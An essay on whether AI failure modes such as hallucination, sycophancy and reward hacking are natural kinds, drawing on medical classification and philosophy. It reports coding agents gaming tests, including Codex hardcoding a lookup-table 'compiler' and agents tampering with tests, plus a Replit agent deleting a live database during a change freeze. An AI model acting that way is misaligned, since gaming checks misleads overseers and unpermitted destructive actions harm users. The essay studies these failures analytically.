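# Are AI failure modes natural kinds, or can they be subdivided at will?

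## What counts as a failure, a failure mode and a natural kind

Researchers and engineers sort the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems into named types. In a *hallucination*, a language model presents a falsehood as fact. In *sycophancy*, it sacrifices accuracy to agree with the user. In *reward hacking*, an AI system scores well on a measure of success without doing the work that the measure is meant to track. Researchers often arrange such types in a taxonomy, a set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them.

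Philosophers of science have long asked whether categories follow divisions that already exist or divisions that people impose. They call a group a *natural kind* if its members belong together because of how the world is, so that what we learn from some members holds for others. If hallucination in AI models is a natural kind, a fix that works on one model has a fair chance of working on the next, but there is no reason to expect that if "hallucination" is only a convenient label for unrelated problems.

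### One failure under four headings

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises software with little supervision. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave such agents 30 programming tasks and scored the results on two sets of tests. The agents could see the first set, which checks features one at a time, but not the second, which combines the same features as a real user would. One task was to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a machine can run. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex used an existing compiler to run the visible test programs and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each incoming program in the table and emitted code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

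Someone who classifies this failure by behaviour will call it hardcoding. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), another set of tests for reward hacking, has a hardcoding category that also includes programs that read the answers from the test file.

Classifying the case by its cause gives it a different label and groups it with different cases. Codex was working inside a search procedure that keeps several draft programs and ranks them by visible score. The procedure ranked the table above a genuine 7,900-line compiler from earlier in the same run, which had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. On this reading, the cause is optimisation against a flawed measure. But that label also covers the database programs in which agents wrote a separate handler for each query command. One of these passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the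 handlers could not pass information to one another. Zhao and colleagues do not regard that as a deliberate exploit.

If we classify failures by harm, the compiler is defective software with good test results, and it belongs with any program whose testers missed the defect, including one that a careful human wrote. Classifying by remedy gives a different grouping again. When the researchers let agents see tests that combine features, the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. So classifying by remedy may well separate two failures that classifying by cause puts together.

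The same choice arises in medicine. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing failures of clinical AI, has reviewers record the trigger that exposed the weakness, the mechanism, the effect on the patient's care, and the corrective action. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found 178 failures among 148 patients and separated the reasons for a failure from its observable form. A clinician then graded each failure, on a scale from no harm to death, by the harm that would probably follow if staff acted on the system's advice without checking it. Under such a scheme, two failures with the same observable form could fall at opposite ends of the harm scale.

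Counts therefore mean little until we know what the researchers were counting. A list of nine harms, for example, does not contradict a list of fourteen errors. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the point about earlier taxonomies that errors, harms, risks and breakdowns of function are not interchangeable units.

### Failure as departure from a standard

All four headings apply only when something has gone wrong. A failure is a departure from a standard, and a *failure event* is one occasion on which a system does not do what it was supposed to do. Dependability engineering studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system. In that field, *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a service failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. Service is correct when it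 implements the system's function, which is what the system is intended to do. A system can fail by breaking its specification, the written description of its function, or because the specification describes the function badly. In the second case, the system can meet every requirement in the specification and still fail.

The definition leaves open whose intention counts. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, use the designer's intention. They say an AI system fails when its decision goes against the objectives people designed it for. But even a single designer has more than one standard. According to Analytics India Magazine, the AI laboratory DeepMind separates the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the blueprint actually used to build the system) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves).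 If we treat the visible tests in the compiler case as the design specification, Codex very nearly met it but failed to meet the ideal specification.

Users also have their own standards. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on all changes. The founder had not permitted this, whatever Replit had designed the agent to do. The law can set another standard. Amazon built a tool to pick out the best applicants for software jobs, and it rated women's CVs below men's. Chanda and Banerjee think the tool had probably learned from the CVs of Amazon's strongest engineers, who were mostly men. If the aim was only to find people who resembled those engineers, the tool may have worked, but its ratings could still break a law against sex discrimination.

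The choice of standard can greatly change the measured rate of failure. In nine of the 154 problems in *EvilGenie*, the tests either contradict the problem statement or reject correct answers. For some of these, an agent has almost no way to pass except to hardcode the answers or tamper with the tests. Codex hardcoded answers in four of the nine, and in one of the other 145. Gabor and colleagues define reward hacking by the designer's intent, which is hard to tell in these nine cases. They also found many partial solutions, programs that handle small inputs properly but, for instance, return a fixed guess for large ones. They class these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, and concede that one might see them as an honest best effort. On the 145 clear problems, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running a model from 2025, has a reward hacking rate of about 2% if partial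 solutions are excluded and about 23% if they are included.

### Four levels that are easy to confuse

Talk of "failure modes" often slides between the events themselves and the names people give them. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, separate four levels:

| Level | What it contains | In the compiler case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Failure events | Particular errors that someone observed | The run that produced the 2,900-line table |
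| 2. Failure categories | Labels that researchers choose for groups of events | "Hardcoded test cases" |
| 3. Failure modes | The recurring ways of failing that the labels are meant to capture | Whatever this run has in common with others like it, if anything |
| 4. Interventions | The repairs that engineers apply | Hidden tests, or a different rule for choosing among drafts |

The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations, not taken from their paper. The fourth level does not correspond one-to-one with the second. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that giving a language model a tool that runs Python code can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, list handling and dates, which a taxonomist might well list as five categories.

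The dispute over natural kinds concerns the third level, but published counts come from the second. The survey ErrorAtlas sorts the failures of 83 models into 17 categories, which is the number of labels its researchers settled on. Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody can measure the third level directly, that they use the second as a noisy stand-in for it, and that the distance between the two is unmeasured. The same caution applies to their own estimates of how fast lists of failures grow.

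The number of failure modes researchers count depends on how they split and merge categories. Wang and colleagues derived 12 categories from 695 incidents involving AI agents. They split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, which is why "no timely intervention" is separate from "intervention or handoff failure". They merged categories that seemed to describe the same breakdown from different positions. Both rules are sensible for people who design controls for users, but a team interested in what the developer could have done might have split the categories differently and arrived at a different number.

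One can also doubt that the third level contains a list at all. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) built a program that derives failure categories from the records of an agent's work. They define a failure mode as a recurring way in which an agent's run deviates from its intended outcome, so they accept that failures recur. But they avoid saying that the program "infers" a taxonomy, because the word would suggest a "hidden ground-truth taxonomy waiting to be recovered", and they think there is none. They say this only to explain their wording and do not argue for it. Calling something a noisy stand-in, however, assumes that there is something it stands in for, so the two papers start from opposite assumptions about what a failure category is.

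### What people ask of a natural kind

Brzović (2018) observes in *Natural Kinds* that there are perhaps innumerable ways to sort things, and people usually assume that one group of classifications is privileged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes the privileged ones as groupings that reflect the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions.

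The chemical elements are the standard example of natural kinds. An atom of chlorine has 17 protons and an atom of argon has 18, and no element lies between them. A chemist who has studied a few samples of chlorine can predict how a new sample will react with sodium. The number of protons explains the reaction because it determines how many electrons the atom can share or take. A filter that removes chlorine from one town's water should also remove it from another's. We would want failure modes to support prediction, explanation and intervention too.

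A weed is a plant that grows where someone does not want it. Knowing that a plant is a weed does not tell us how deep its roots go or which poison will kill it. The category is useful to gardeners, but what we learn about one weed does not carry over to others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a starker example, "round and green things", which includes some apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. These have nothing in common beyond being round and green.

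Failures depend on a human standard, but that alone doesn't count against failure modes being natural kinds. Marriage is a convention, yet according to the same encyclopedia, married and unmarried men in many societies differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, none of which is part of the definition of marriage. Many philosophers accept kinds of artifact and of social fact for this reason. A standard determines which events are failures, but finding out whether those events have anything else in common takes investigation.

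Investigation can also show that a familiar name covers more than one kind, as when jade turned out to be two distinct minerals. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in the software that connects applications to language models, gives a similar example. A server that refuses further requests returns the error code 429. One possible cause is many programs retrying at once, which engineers fix by spreading out the retries. Another is a fault that keeps the server's slots occupied after the work is done, which they fix by freeing the slots. Classifying by symptom groups the two together and gives little guidance on how to repair the next case. Each may still be a kind in its own right. Some philosophers say the same of memory, arguing that the broad category may not be a natural kind while its subtypes, memory for episodes and memory for facts, may be.

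### Real boundaries and a last level

Whether any boundaries between failures are real is a different question from whether failures can be divided into smaller groups without end. A boundary is real in this sense if it would be there whoever drew up the list. People who doubt that failure modes are natural kinds often argue that one can always divide them further, which treats the two questions as one.

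Whether a group is real and whether it can be subdivided are separate questions. Chlorine in nature is a mixture of atoms with 18 neutrons and atoms with 20. This division is as sharp as any in chemistry, but it doesn't move the line between chlorine and argon. Real groups can even have endless real subgroups. The even numbers contain the multiples of four, which contain the multiples of eight, and so on, and no one decides where these groups begin. Conversely, a school that marks essays from A to E stops dividing at five grades, though there may be no gap in quality between the lowest B and the highest C.

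The compiler example shows that the two questions are separate. Zhao and colleagues describe a spectrum from explicit exploits, such as the lookup table, to subtler failures, such as the database handlers. We can ask whether a real line separates those two or they are points on one range, which is a question about boundaries. We can also ask whether lookup tables divide into tables the agent writes into the program and tables it reads from the test file, and those into smaller groups again, which is a question about the last level. One could answer yes to both questions, or no to both.

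There may also be many real boundaries that cross one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Dupré holds that there are countless legitimate ways to divide the world into kinds and that the differences they pick out are real. Florists count calla lilies as lilies, while botanists place them outside the genus *Lilium*, and Dupré thinks neither group is mistaken. If failures are like that, the four ways of classifying the compiler could all be correct.

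There are three positions on whether AI failure modes are natural kinds. The first is that they are, because shared causes produce the failures in each mode and keep their properties together, which the philosopher Richard Boyd called a property cluster. The second is that people define failure categories to suit a purpose, as gardeners do with weeds, so a new purpose can justify a new division. The third is that failures differ by degree along continuous scales, and people choose where to draw every line between categories.

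## The view that failure modes are kinds held together by shared causes

Realists, who think failure modes are natural kinds, can draw on two main accounts of what holds a kind together. In the older, stricter account, all members of a kind share an essence. In the newer one, they share causes that make certain properties tend to occur together.

### Essences

An essence is a property that every member of a kind must have and that nothing else has. The best-known arguments for essences come from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out. Kripke imagines a metal that looks like gold but lacks gold's atomic number, 79. We would say it is not gold. If we learned instead that gold's yellow colour had always been an optical illusion, we would still call it gold. Putnam imagines a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is not made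 of H2O, and argues that this liquid is not water. In both cases, a hidden structure determines what belongs to the kind.

Elements suit this account because every atom has a whole number of protons. It works less well for species because, according to the encyclopedia, no sequence of genes is present in all fruit flies of the species *Drosophila melanogaster* and in nothing else. Many diseases are like species in this way. Two people with lupus can have different symptoms, and doctors know of no single gene or antibody that every patient has and everyone else lacks.

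Malfunctions raise a further problem because philosophers usually look for an essence inside the thing itself, but whether something has failed depends on a standard outside it. A language model may name a country's president in the same words, by the same internal process, before and after a new president takes office, and be wrong only afterwards. A realist about failure modes therefore needs a theory that doesn't rely on essences.

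### Property clusters

This view usually relies on Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters, which starts from the fact that certain properties tend to occur together. *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon, 2015) illustrates the theory with dogs, which tend to have four legs, two eyes and one mouth. Membership does not require any one of these properties, since a dog that loses a leg is still a dog.

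The properties of dogs occur together because dogs have common ancestors, develop in similar ways and live in similar conditions. Boyd called such causes homeostatic mechanisms because, in the clearest cases, they work against departures from the cluster. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a worm that lives at vents on the ocean floor. It has no gut and depends on bacteria inside its body for food, so a worm born without a property the bacteria need will not survive. Boyd used "mechanism" loosely, however, for anything that keeps the properties occurring together.

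The mechanism then explains why we can reason by induction from cases we have examined to cases we haven't. A vet who has seen how a drug affects a hundred dogs can expect much the same effect in the next one, because the causes that made those dogs alike also acted on it, whereas no such causes make weeds alike.

Boyd also allowed that people can name and use a kind before they know what holds it together. Researchers name a category because it seems to support predictions, look for the mechanism, and revise the category if they find something unexpected. So "hallucination" could name a kind even though its mechanism is in dispute, and the category could later lose members or split in two.

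But the philosopher Carl Craver doubts that Boyd's theory can be fully realist, because people have to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind and where one ends and another begins. An engineer could blame hallucination on training a model to predict the next word, which is a cause of nearly everything a language model does, or on a particular gap in the training data, which causes only a few errors. If the mechanism that defines a failure mode is broader than the gap but narrower than the training objective, our interests may have helped to pick it out.

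In *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, Khalidi (2015) keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but drops the requirement that a mechanism hold the cluster steady. Gold, for example, doesn't need such a mechanism. Its core properties are its atomic number and one of the few mass numbers that give a stable nucleus. These cause other properties of the atom, such as its radius, and, when enough atoms come together under ordinary conditions, the density and melting point of the metal. If we draw each cause as an arrow to its effect, a natural kind is a point from which many arrows lead.

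On this account, a kind is more natural the more effects it has and the more reliably they follow. Electrons have few characteristic properties, but these hold strictly, while tigers have many that allow exceptions. Kinds can also lack sharp boundaries. To illustrate this, Khalidi cites the 19th-century philosopher William Whewell, who said that scattered trees on a plain do not stop us from speaking of the separate forests on two hills.

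Khalidi's theory also excludes some clusters. He imagines a factory that makes identical widgets on a billionaire's whim. Every widget has the same mass, length and material, but only because the blueprint requires it. None of these properties causes another, and together they cause nothing further, so the widgets are not a natural kind. A test set can make failures look like a natural kind in the same way. If researchers write 500 medical questions in one format to provoke false answers, the failures will share a topic and a style because the researchers chose both.

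### General paresis

General paresis was one of many psychiatric syndromes, or sets of symptoms that tend to occur together, seen in 19th-century asylums. Patients developed delusions of grandeur, slurred speech and tremor, then dementia and paralysis, and most died within a few years. Some doctors suspected syphilis, while others blamed drink, overwork or heredity. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of paresis. From the 1940s doctors could treat the infection with penicillin.

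Paresis fits both Boyd's theory and Khalidi's. The infection damages the brain, which produces the symptoms, and a drug that kills the bacterium in one patient should also kill it in another. Knowing the cause also changed how doctors classified cases. Tabes dorsalis, a spinal cord disease that makes people unsteady on their feet, looks different from paresis but is another late form of syphilis. A patient with delusions of grandeur but no infection did not have paresis. The causal link is loose, since most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, but it is strong enough to support treatment.

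Most of the other syndromes in those asylums did not prove to be single diseases, and schizophrenia still has no single known cause. A doctor in 1880 could not have told from the descriptions which syndrome would prove to be one disease.

### Two groups within one lung syndrome

Researchers often have no bacterium to look for and must start from measurements. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is probably the strongest modern case of subtypes discovered by statistics. In ARDS, inflammation fills both lungs with fluid and the blood gets too little oxygen. Pneumonia, sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) or an injury can cause it.

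Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues (2014), in *Subphenotypes in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, applied latent class analysis to data on 1,022 patients from two completed trials, ARMA and ALVEOLI, analyzing each trial separately. This method assumes that the patients come from some number of hidden groups. For each number, it finds the typical values for every group that best account for the data, and it gives each patient a probability of belonging to each group. They used clinical measurements and eight substances in the blood, all recorded before the trial treatments began, and left out the patients' outcomes.

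Two groups emerged in both trials. The smaller, hyperinflammatory group had more inflammatory substances in the blood, more acidic blood and more shock (dangerously low blood pressure). The larger group is now called hypoinflammatory. Famous, Delucchi and colleagues then found the same two groups in a third trial, FACTT (*Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Subphenotypes Respond Differently to Randomized Fluid Management Strategy*, 2017). The death rates given below for the first two trials come from the review *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*.

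| Trial | Patients | Hypoinflammatory group: size, deaths within 90 days | Hyperinflammatory group: size, deaths within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA | 473 | 318, 23% | 155, 44% |
| ALVEOLI | 549 | 404, 19% | 145, 51% |
| FACTT | 1,000 | 727, 22% | 273, 45% |

The groups also responded differently to treatment. FACTT randomly assigned patients to receive more or less fluid and found no difference in deaths at 60 days. Famous and colleagues looked at deaths within 90 days in each group. In the hypoinflammatory group, 18% of patients died with more fluid and 26% with less. In the hyperinflammatory group the effect was reversed, with 50% dying with more fluid and 40% with less. A difference this large between the effects in the two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0039). In ALVEOLI, which compared higher and lower air pressure in the lungs at the end of each breath, the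 effect on deaths also differed between the groups, though the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.049).

Famous and colleagues tested whether the method had simply separated the sicker patients from the less sick. They used a standard severity score in place of the groups, and the score did not predict who would benefit from more fluid. The groups also do not follow the original cause of the illness, since the patients with sepsis split almost evenly between them. *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts* counts five randomised trials in which the two groups have appeared, and three in which they responded differently to treatment.

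These analyses are all post hoc, meaning that researchers drew the groups after the trials were over. Comparisons within each group are still fair, because patients were randomly assigned to treatments and group membership depends only on measurements taken before treatment. But the trials weren't designed to compare the groups, and an analyst who tests several treatments and outcomes will sometimes find a difference by luck. Famous and colleagues had at least predicted that more fluid would harm the hyperinflammatory group. They were right about deaths, but the effect of fluid on days without a ventilator did not differ significantly between the groups. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, a review of ventilation in ARDS, treats the results on air pressure as hypotheses to test. In *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, Shao, Bai and colleagues (2026) say that doctors should not choose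 drugs by group until there have been trials that classify patients before randomising them.

The choice of two groups was also partly a judgement. In the 2014 study, two groups fitted the data significantly better than one, and three did not significantly improve on two. But another standard measure, which balances closeness of fit against the number of groups, kept improving up to five groups, the most tested. Calfee and colleagues stayed with two partly because a third group would have held 46 patients in one trial and only four in the other. FACTT showed the same pattern. Other data can give a different number. *Identification of distinct clinical phenotypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome* used only clinical data, from 3,875 patients, and found three groups.

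It is also unclear what the two groups represent. Shao and colleagues report that they appear in patients on ventilators who do not have ARDS, so they may be two forms of critical illness in general. Some patients move from the hyperinflammatory group to the other over time. Sorting patients by substances in lung fluid produced groups that did not match the ones from blood. *Current Insights into Clinical, Molecular, and Therapeutic Approaches*, another review, distinguishes a *subphenotype*, a subgroup that researchers can find again, from an *endotype*, which has a specific mechanism behind it. The ARDS groups qualify as subphenotypes, and their different responses to treatment are a reason to look for mechanisms that would make them endotypes.

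### What realists should expect of AI failures

The medical cases suggest that if an AI failure mode is a natural kind, its failures should appear together, share a mechanism, respond to the same remedy and recur in new models. If sycophancy is one kind, for example, a model that abandons correct answers when users object should also tend to praise bad essays and echo the user's politics. The association has to be stronger than general weakness would produce, since a weak model does badly at most things.

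These behaviours should also come from the same process inside the model, which researchers can test by experimenting on its internals. Training that stops a model from abandoning correct answers should make it praise fewer bad essays, even if that training included no essays.

A shared remedy does not show that two failures are of one kind, since penicillin treats some throat infections as well as syphilis. A remedy that helps with one failure and not another is more informative, provided that engineers applied it properly to both. In *SpecBench*, for example, showing agents the combined tests helped on the database task but not on the compiler task. A realist could reply that the two tasks produced different kinds of failure, but would then need independent evidence of the difference.

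Finally, the failure should recur in new models that share its cause, including models from other companies. Its pattern has to recur too, including which errors occur together and what reduces them. A recurring name isn't enough, because every new model will state some falsehoods, and people will go on reporting these as hallucinations however mixed a group they are.

### AI failures described as syndromes

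*Psychopathia Machinalis*, by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami (2025), lists 32 AI dysfunctions in seven groups, in the format of a psychiatric manual. Each entry has a description, diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human analogue and possible remedies. For instance, "synthetic confabulation" covers plausible but false output. It is named after the way people with memory disorders fill gaps with invented memories without meaning to deceive. Watson and Hessami offer the human disorders as analogies and do not claim that AI systems are mentally ill.

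The entries have the parts of a kind under Boyd's theory: a cluster of features, a cause, and a remedy that should carry over to new cases. But the framework is conceptual, and its causes are presumed. To show that synthetic confabulation is a single kind, someone would have to measure its features in many models and find that the features rise and fall together, as Calfee and colleagues did with patients. Examples of invented court cases and invented dates show that both failures happen, but the two could have different causes. The human analogue doesn't show that they share a cause either, because a person and a language model can behave alike for different reasons.

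The 32 entries are best read as hypotheses. Some may turn out to have a single cause, as general paresis did, but others may be like the syndromes classified alongside it, for which no single cause was ever found.

### The objection that property clusters fit science badly

Ereshefsky and Reydon object to Boyd's theory itself. They think a theory of natural kinds should match the categories of successful science, and that Boyd's property clusters leave out some kinds that science recognizes and include others that it rejects.

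The theory leaves out kinds that scientists use. Microbiologists commonly require about 70% similarity between the DNA of two bacteria before they place them in one species. They chose that figure because genetic and visible similarities tend to coincide there, and they want stable groups that are easy to identify, whatever causes them. Other kinds depend on function. Spiders and hawks are both predators because they hunt, though their bodies are very different. Still other kinds have members that differ in lasting ways, as when one species includes both caterpillars and butterflies.

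The theory also allows kinds that scientists reject. Biologists classify species by ancestry, so two lineages with no common history are separate species even if their members are very alike. Ereshefsky and Reydon argue that Boyd's theory would classify them as one species if they were similar enough.

Some of these problems can be fixed. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism*, for example, uses information theory to redefine co-occurrence so that a species with several forms can still be a cluster. The best general reply is that Boyd never meant his theory to cover every scientific category. Khalidi points out that Boyd did not apply his model to all natural kinds, and Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, argues that the popular version of the theory differs from Boyd's own. On this reading, property clusters explain how one important type of natural kind supports induction.

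Ereshefsky and Reydon object that restricting natural kinds to those that support induction settles the matter before anyone has looked at what scientists do. This may be a fair criticism of a general theory of science, but it has less force for AI failure modes. Engineers want to predict whether the next model will fail in the same way and whether the same fix will work, and both predictions rely on induction. A category that supports no induction could still be useful for counting failures.

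Functional kinds are a greater difficulty for the realist, because most failure categories describe what a system did, not how it did it. One agent may hack its reward by storing the expected outputs and another by rewriting the tests, and their internal processes may have little in common. If so, the realist can say that "reward hacking" names several kinds, just as "jade" names two different minerals. This preserves the theory, but the realist must then give up any familiar category whose members turn out to have different mechanisms.

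## The view that failure categories are drawn to suit a purpose

The second position on failure modes is that people draw the categories to suit a purpose. It starts from the observation that a category can be useful even if its members have different mechanisms. For example, an auditor who wants to know how often coding agents cheat on tests needs a category such as "reward hacking", whether the agents cheat in one way or in ten.

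In its strong version, this view holds that any division of failures is as good as any other, while the moderate version holds that several divisions are legitimate and which one to use depends on the purpose. Suppose a hospital wants to know which drugs its AI system handles badly, but sorts the system's errors by day of the week. On the moderate version this is a mistake, because the hospital can't learn anything about the drugs from the day. On the strong version it is no worse than sorting by drug. Few people would defend that conclusion, but it is easy to reach by reasoning that, because people choose the categories, only their choice supports them.

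### Promiscuous realism and practical kinds

In the best-known form of the moderate claim, florists and botanists can classify lilies differently and both be right. Dupré (2025), in *Disorder*, calls this promiscuous realism, because the kinds people use are many and often overlap but reflect properties that things really have. One of his examples is cedar. In Europe the wood generally comes from *Cedrus* trees. Americans often line chests with eastern red cedar, a juniper that also repels moths. Western red cedar is a cypress that resists rot and is good for outdoor work. A botanist separates the three trees, but a carpenter has good reason to call them all cedar, and a customer who buys any of them can expect it to resist rot.

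Some philosophers object that natural kinds were always supposed to be the kinds of science, so carpenters' categories are irrelevant. Dupré answers that biologists have the same difficulty. They use more than two dozen concepts of species, some based on ancestry and others on ecology, physiology or genetics, and he sees no reason to think that one of them will serve every legitimate purpose. The members of a group cannot be alike in every respect, so people who classify things choose the similarities that matter to their question.

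This argument depends on facts about living things. Dupré (1999) accepts that one classification would clearly be best if organisms came in sharply separated, internally uniform groups, but evolution did not produce such groups. In *Promiscuous Realism*, an earlier reply to a critic, Dupré (1996) said there was no good reason to expect evolution, ecology and bodily form to give the same groups, though there might have been more reason if populations had been more genetically isolated. Promiscuous realism could therefore be true of plants and false of chemical elements. Whether it is true of AI failures depends on whether grouping them by behaviour, cause, harm and remedy gives the same categories. It did not for the C compiler that looked up its answers in a table, but one case cannot settle the matter.

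One can also ask what promiscuous realists are realists about. Chakravartty (2022) points out that rival views of kinds all tend to involve realism about something, and that philosophers often confuse what each view takes to be real with the categories themselves. For example, resistance to rot is a real property of certain woods, but saying that the category "cedar" is real, over and above the woods and their properties, is a further claim. Someone who denies that claim can still agree with Dupré about everything a carpenter needs to know about wood.

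Peter Zachar, a psychologist and philosopher, has defended a similar view of mental disorders. In *Psychiatric disorders* (2015), he gives gold, tigers and tuberculosis as typical natural kinds. He thinks mental disorders are instead practical kinds, which the psychiatrist Aftab describes as stable patterns that we can identify and classify in light of our scientific goals and interests. *Les troubles psychiatriques et le modèle des espèces pratiques*, an article on the model, explains that many decisions can legitimately help define a disorder because the world is so complex. It also rejects eliminativism, the view that we should abandon the categories because they have no essences.

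The word "stable" in this definition rules out the strong claim. Zachar (2002), in *The Practical Kinds Model as a Pragmatist Theory of Classification*, says that pragmatists can value different ways of dividing up the world without accepting that anything goes. For example, a company that gives medical advice might count as sycophancy only cases where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects, while a company that sells a writing tutor might also count praise for bad essays. Either category could be a practical kind if the pattern recurs. "Sycophantic replies to messages with an odd number of words" could not be one unless message length turned out to affect how models behave.

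*How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds* argues that scientific kinds serve practical, political and ethical aims as well as scientific ones. Dupré gives the example of inflation. Prices change at different rates, so an economist has to choose which goods to include and how much weight to give each. If food and rent go up while yachts get cheaper, poor people may face more inflation than the official figure shows. An overall failure rate has the same weakness. If an AI medical assistant makes most of its errors on drugs for rare diseases, a rate that counts every question equally will look good to most patients and mislead the few who take those drugs.

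### The ugly duckling theorem

A theorem that the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 seems to support the strong claim. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling" because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

Suppose we describe a chatbot's failures with three yes-or-no questions. Was the answer false? Had the user suggested it? Did the chatbot cite a source that does not exist? The responses can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, which gives 8 types of failure. A grouping is any set of these types. We can include or leave out each type, so there are 2⁸ = 256 groupings, counting the empty one and the one that contains everything. "False answers" is a grouping of four types. Another grouping, which has no common name, is "false answers that the user suggested, plus correct answers with an invented source".

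We might then measure how similar two types are by counting the groupings that contain both. Such a grouping can include or omit each of the other six types, so there are 2⁶ = 64 of them, whichever two types we choose. Another 64 groupings contain neither, and the remaining 128 contain only one of the two.

A chatbot might give a false answer that the user had suggested and back it up with an invented court case. By this measure, that answer is no more similar to the same answer without the court case than it is to a correct answer that the user hadn't suggested and that reveals someone's home address. This is strange, because the two false answers ought to be more similar.

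If we ignore the odd groupings and count only how many of the three questions have the same answer, similarity depends on which questions we started with. We could keep the question about invented sources and replace the other two with "Do the first and third original questions have the same answer?" and "Do the second and third?"

| Failure | Original questions: false? suggested? invented source? | New questions: invented source? first and third same? second and third same? |
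|---|---|---|
| A. False answer the user suggested, with an invented court case | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes |
| B. The same answer without the court case | Yes, yes, no | No, no, no |
| C. Correct, unprompted answer that reveals a home address | No, no, no | No, yes, yes |

On the original questions, A differs from B in one answer and from C in three. On the new questions, A differs from B in three answers and from C in one. Both sets carry the same information, since anyone who knows the answers to one can work out the answers to the other. The new questions are unnatural, but calling them unnatural already gives some features more weight than others. Judging similarity requires such weights, which can't be derived from logic alone.

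Causes can justify giving some features more weight than others. A program that looks up every citation in a library catalogue would catch invented sources, whether or not the answer was false and whoever suggested it. There is no reason to expect a single repair to work on all the failures for which the first and third questions have the same answer. An engineer repairing the chatbot therefore has a causal reason to give weight to invented sources, and chemists have the same sort of reason to give weight to the number of protons in an atom. The theorem shows that similarity depends on how features are weighted, but not that every weighting is equally good, as the strong claim requires.

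Causal importance can still depend on purpose, because a feature has to be important for some effect. Whether the user had suggested the false answer may matter a great deal to a court assigning blame and not at all to the engineer adding the citation check. Both focus on features with real consequences, but they care about different consequences. A realist can reply that some features, such as the number of protons in an atom, have so many effects that almost everyone would consider them important. If AI failures have features like that, taxonomies made for different purposes should come to resemble one another.

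### Weeds, diseases and failures

Another argument for this position is that something counts as a failure only relative to a standard. Gardeners decide which plants count as weeds, so weeds are not a botanical kind. Philosophers of medicine such as Lawrie Reznek and Rachel Cooper have argued that disease is similar. A condition counts as a disease partly because it is bad for the person who has it, and we can't determine what is bad for people from biology alone. Failure seems to depend on a standard even more clearly than disease does.

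The argument is sound, but it applies only to failures as a whole class. "Failure" could be a human category even if particular failure modes are natural kinds, just as "weed" is not a botanical kind but the dandelion is. A gardener who has dug up one dandelion knows how deep to dig for the next. In *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM* (2016), the philosopher of science Jonathan Tsou argues that some mental disorders, such as schizophrenia and depression, are natural kinds because a set of stable biological mechanisms constitutes each one. Schizophrenia can fit this account without having a single known cause, but the set of mechanisms must be the same across patients. In a later account, Tsou describes genuine mental disorders as biological kinds with harmful effects. Biologists can look for the kind, and people then judge whether its effects are harmful.

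The reply works for dandelions because a botanist can identify one without knowing whether anybody wants it there. Many failure categories can't be identified this way. A hallucination, for example, is false by definition. Suppose that a language model hallucinates when it lacks a fact and guesses. Some of its guesses will be right, and they will come from the same process as the wrong ones. If there is a natural kind here, it is guessing, whether right or wrong, just as the dandelions in a lawn are the same species as those a salad grower plants on purpose. A fix that stops the model from guessing would therefore also remove its correct guesses. A realist can accept all this, but has to say that the failure category covers only the unwanted part of the kind.

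### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which adding noise to an X-ray image changed a model's reading from normal to abnormal. Researchers have disputed whether such a change is simply an error.

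In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that models misread such images because they respond to patterns that people do not use but that help predict the label in real pictures. They altered pictures so that a trained network mistook them for another class, for instance dogs for cats. They then labelled each picture with the mistaken class and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the new training set was full of dogs labelled as cats, yet the new network could recognise cats in ordinary photographs it had never seen. On their account, this worked because the alterations contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

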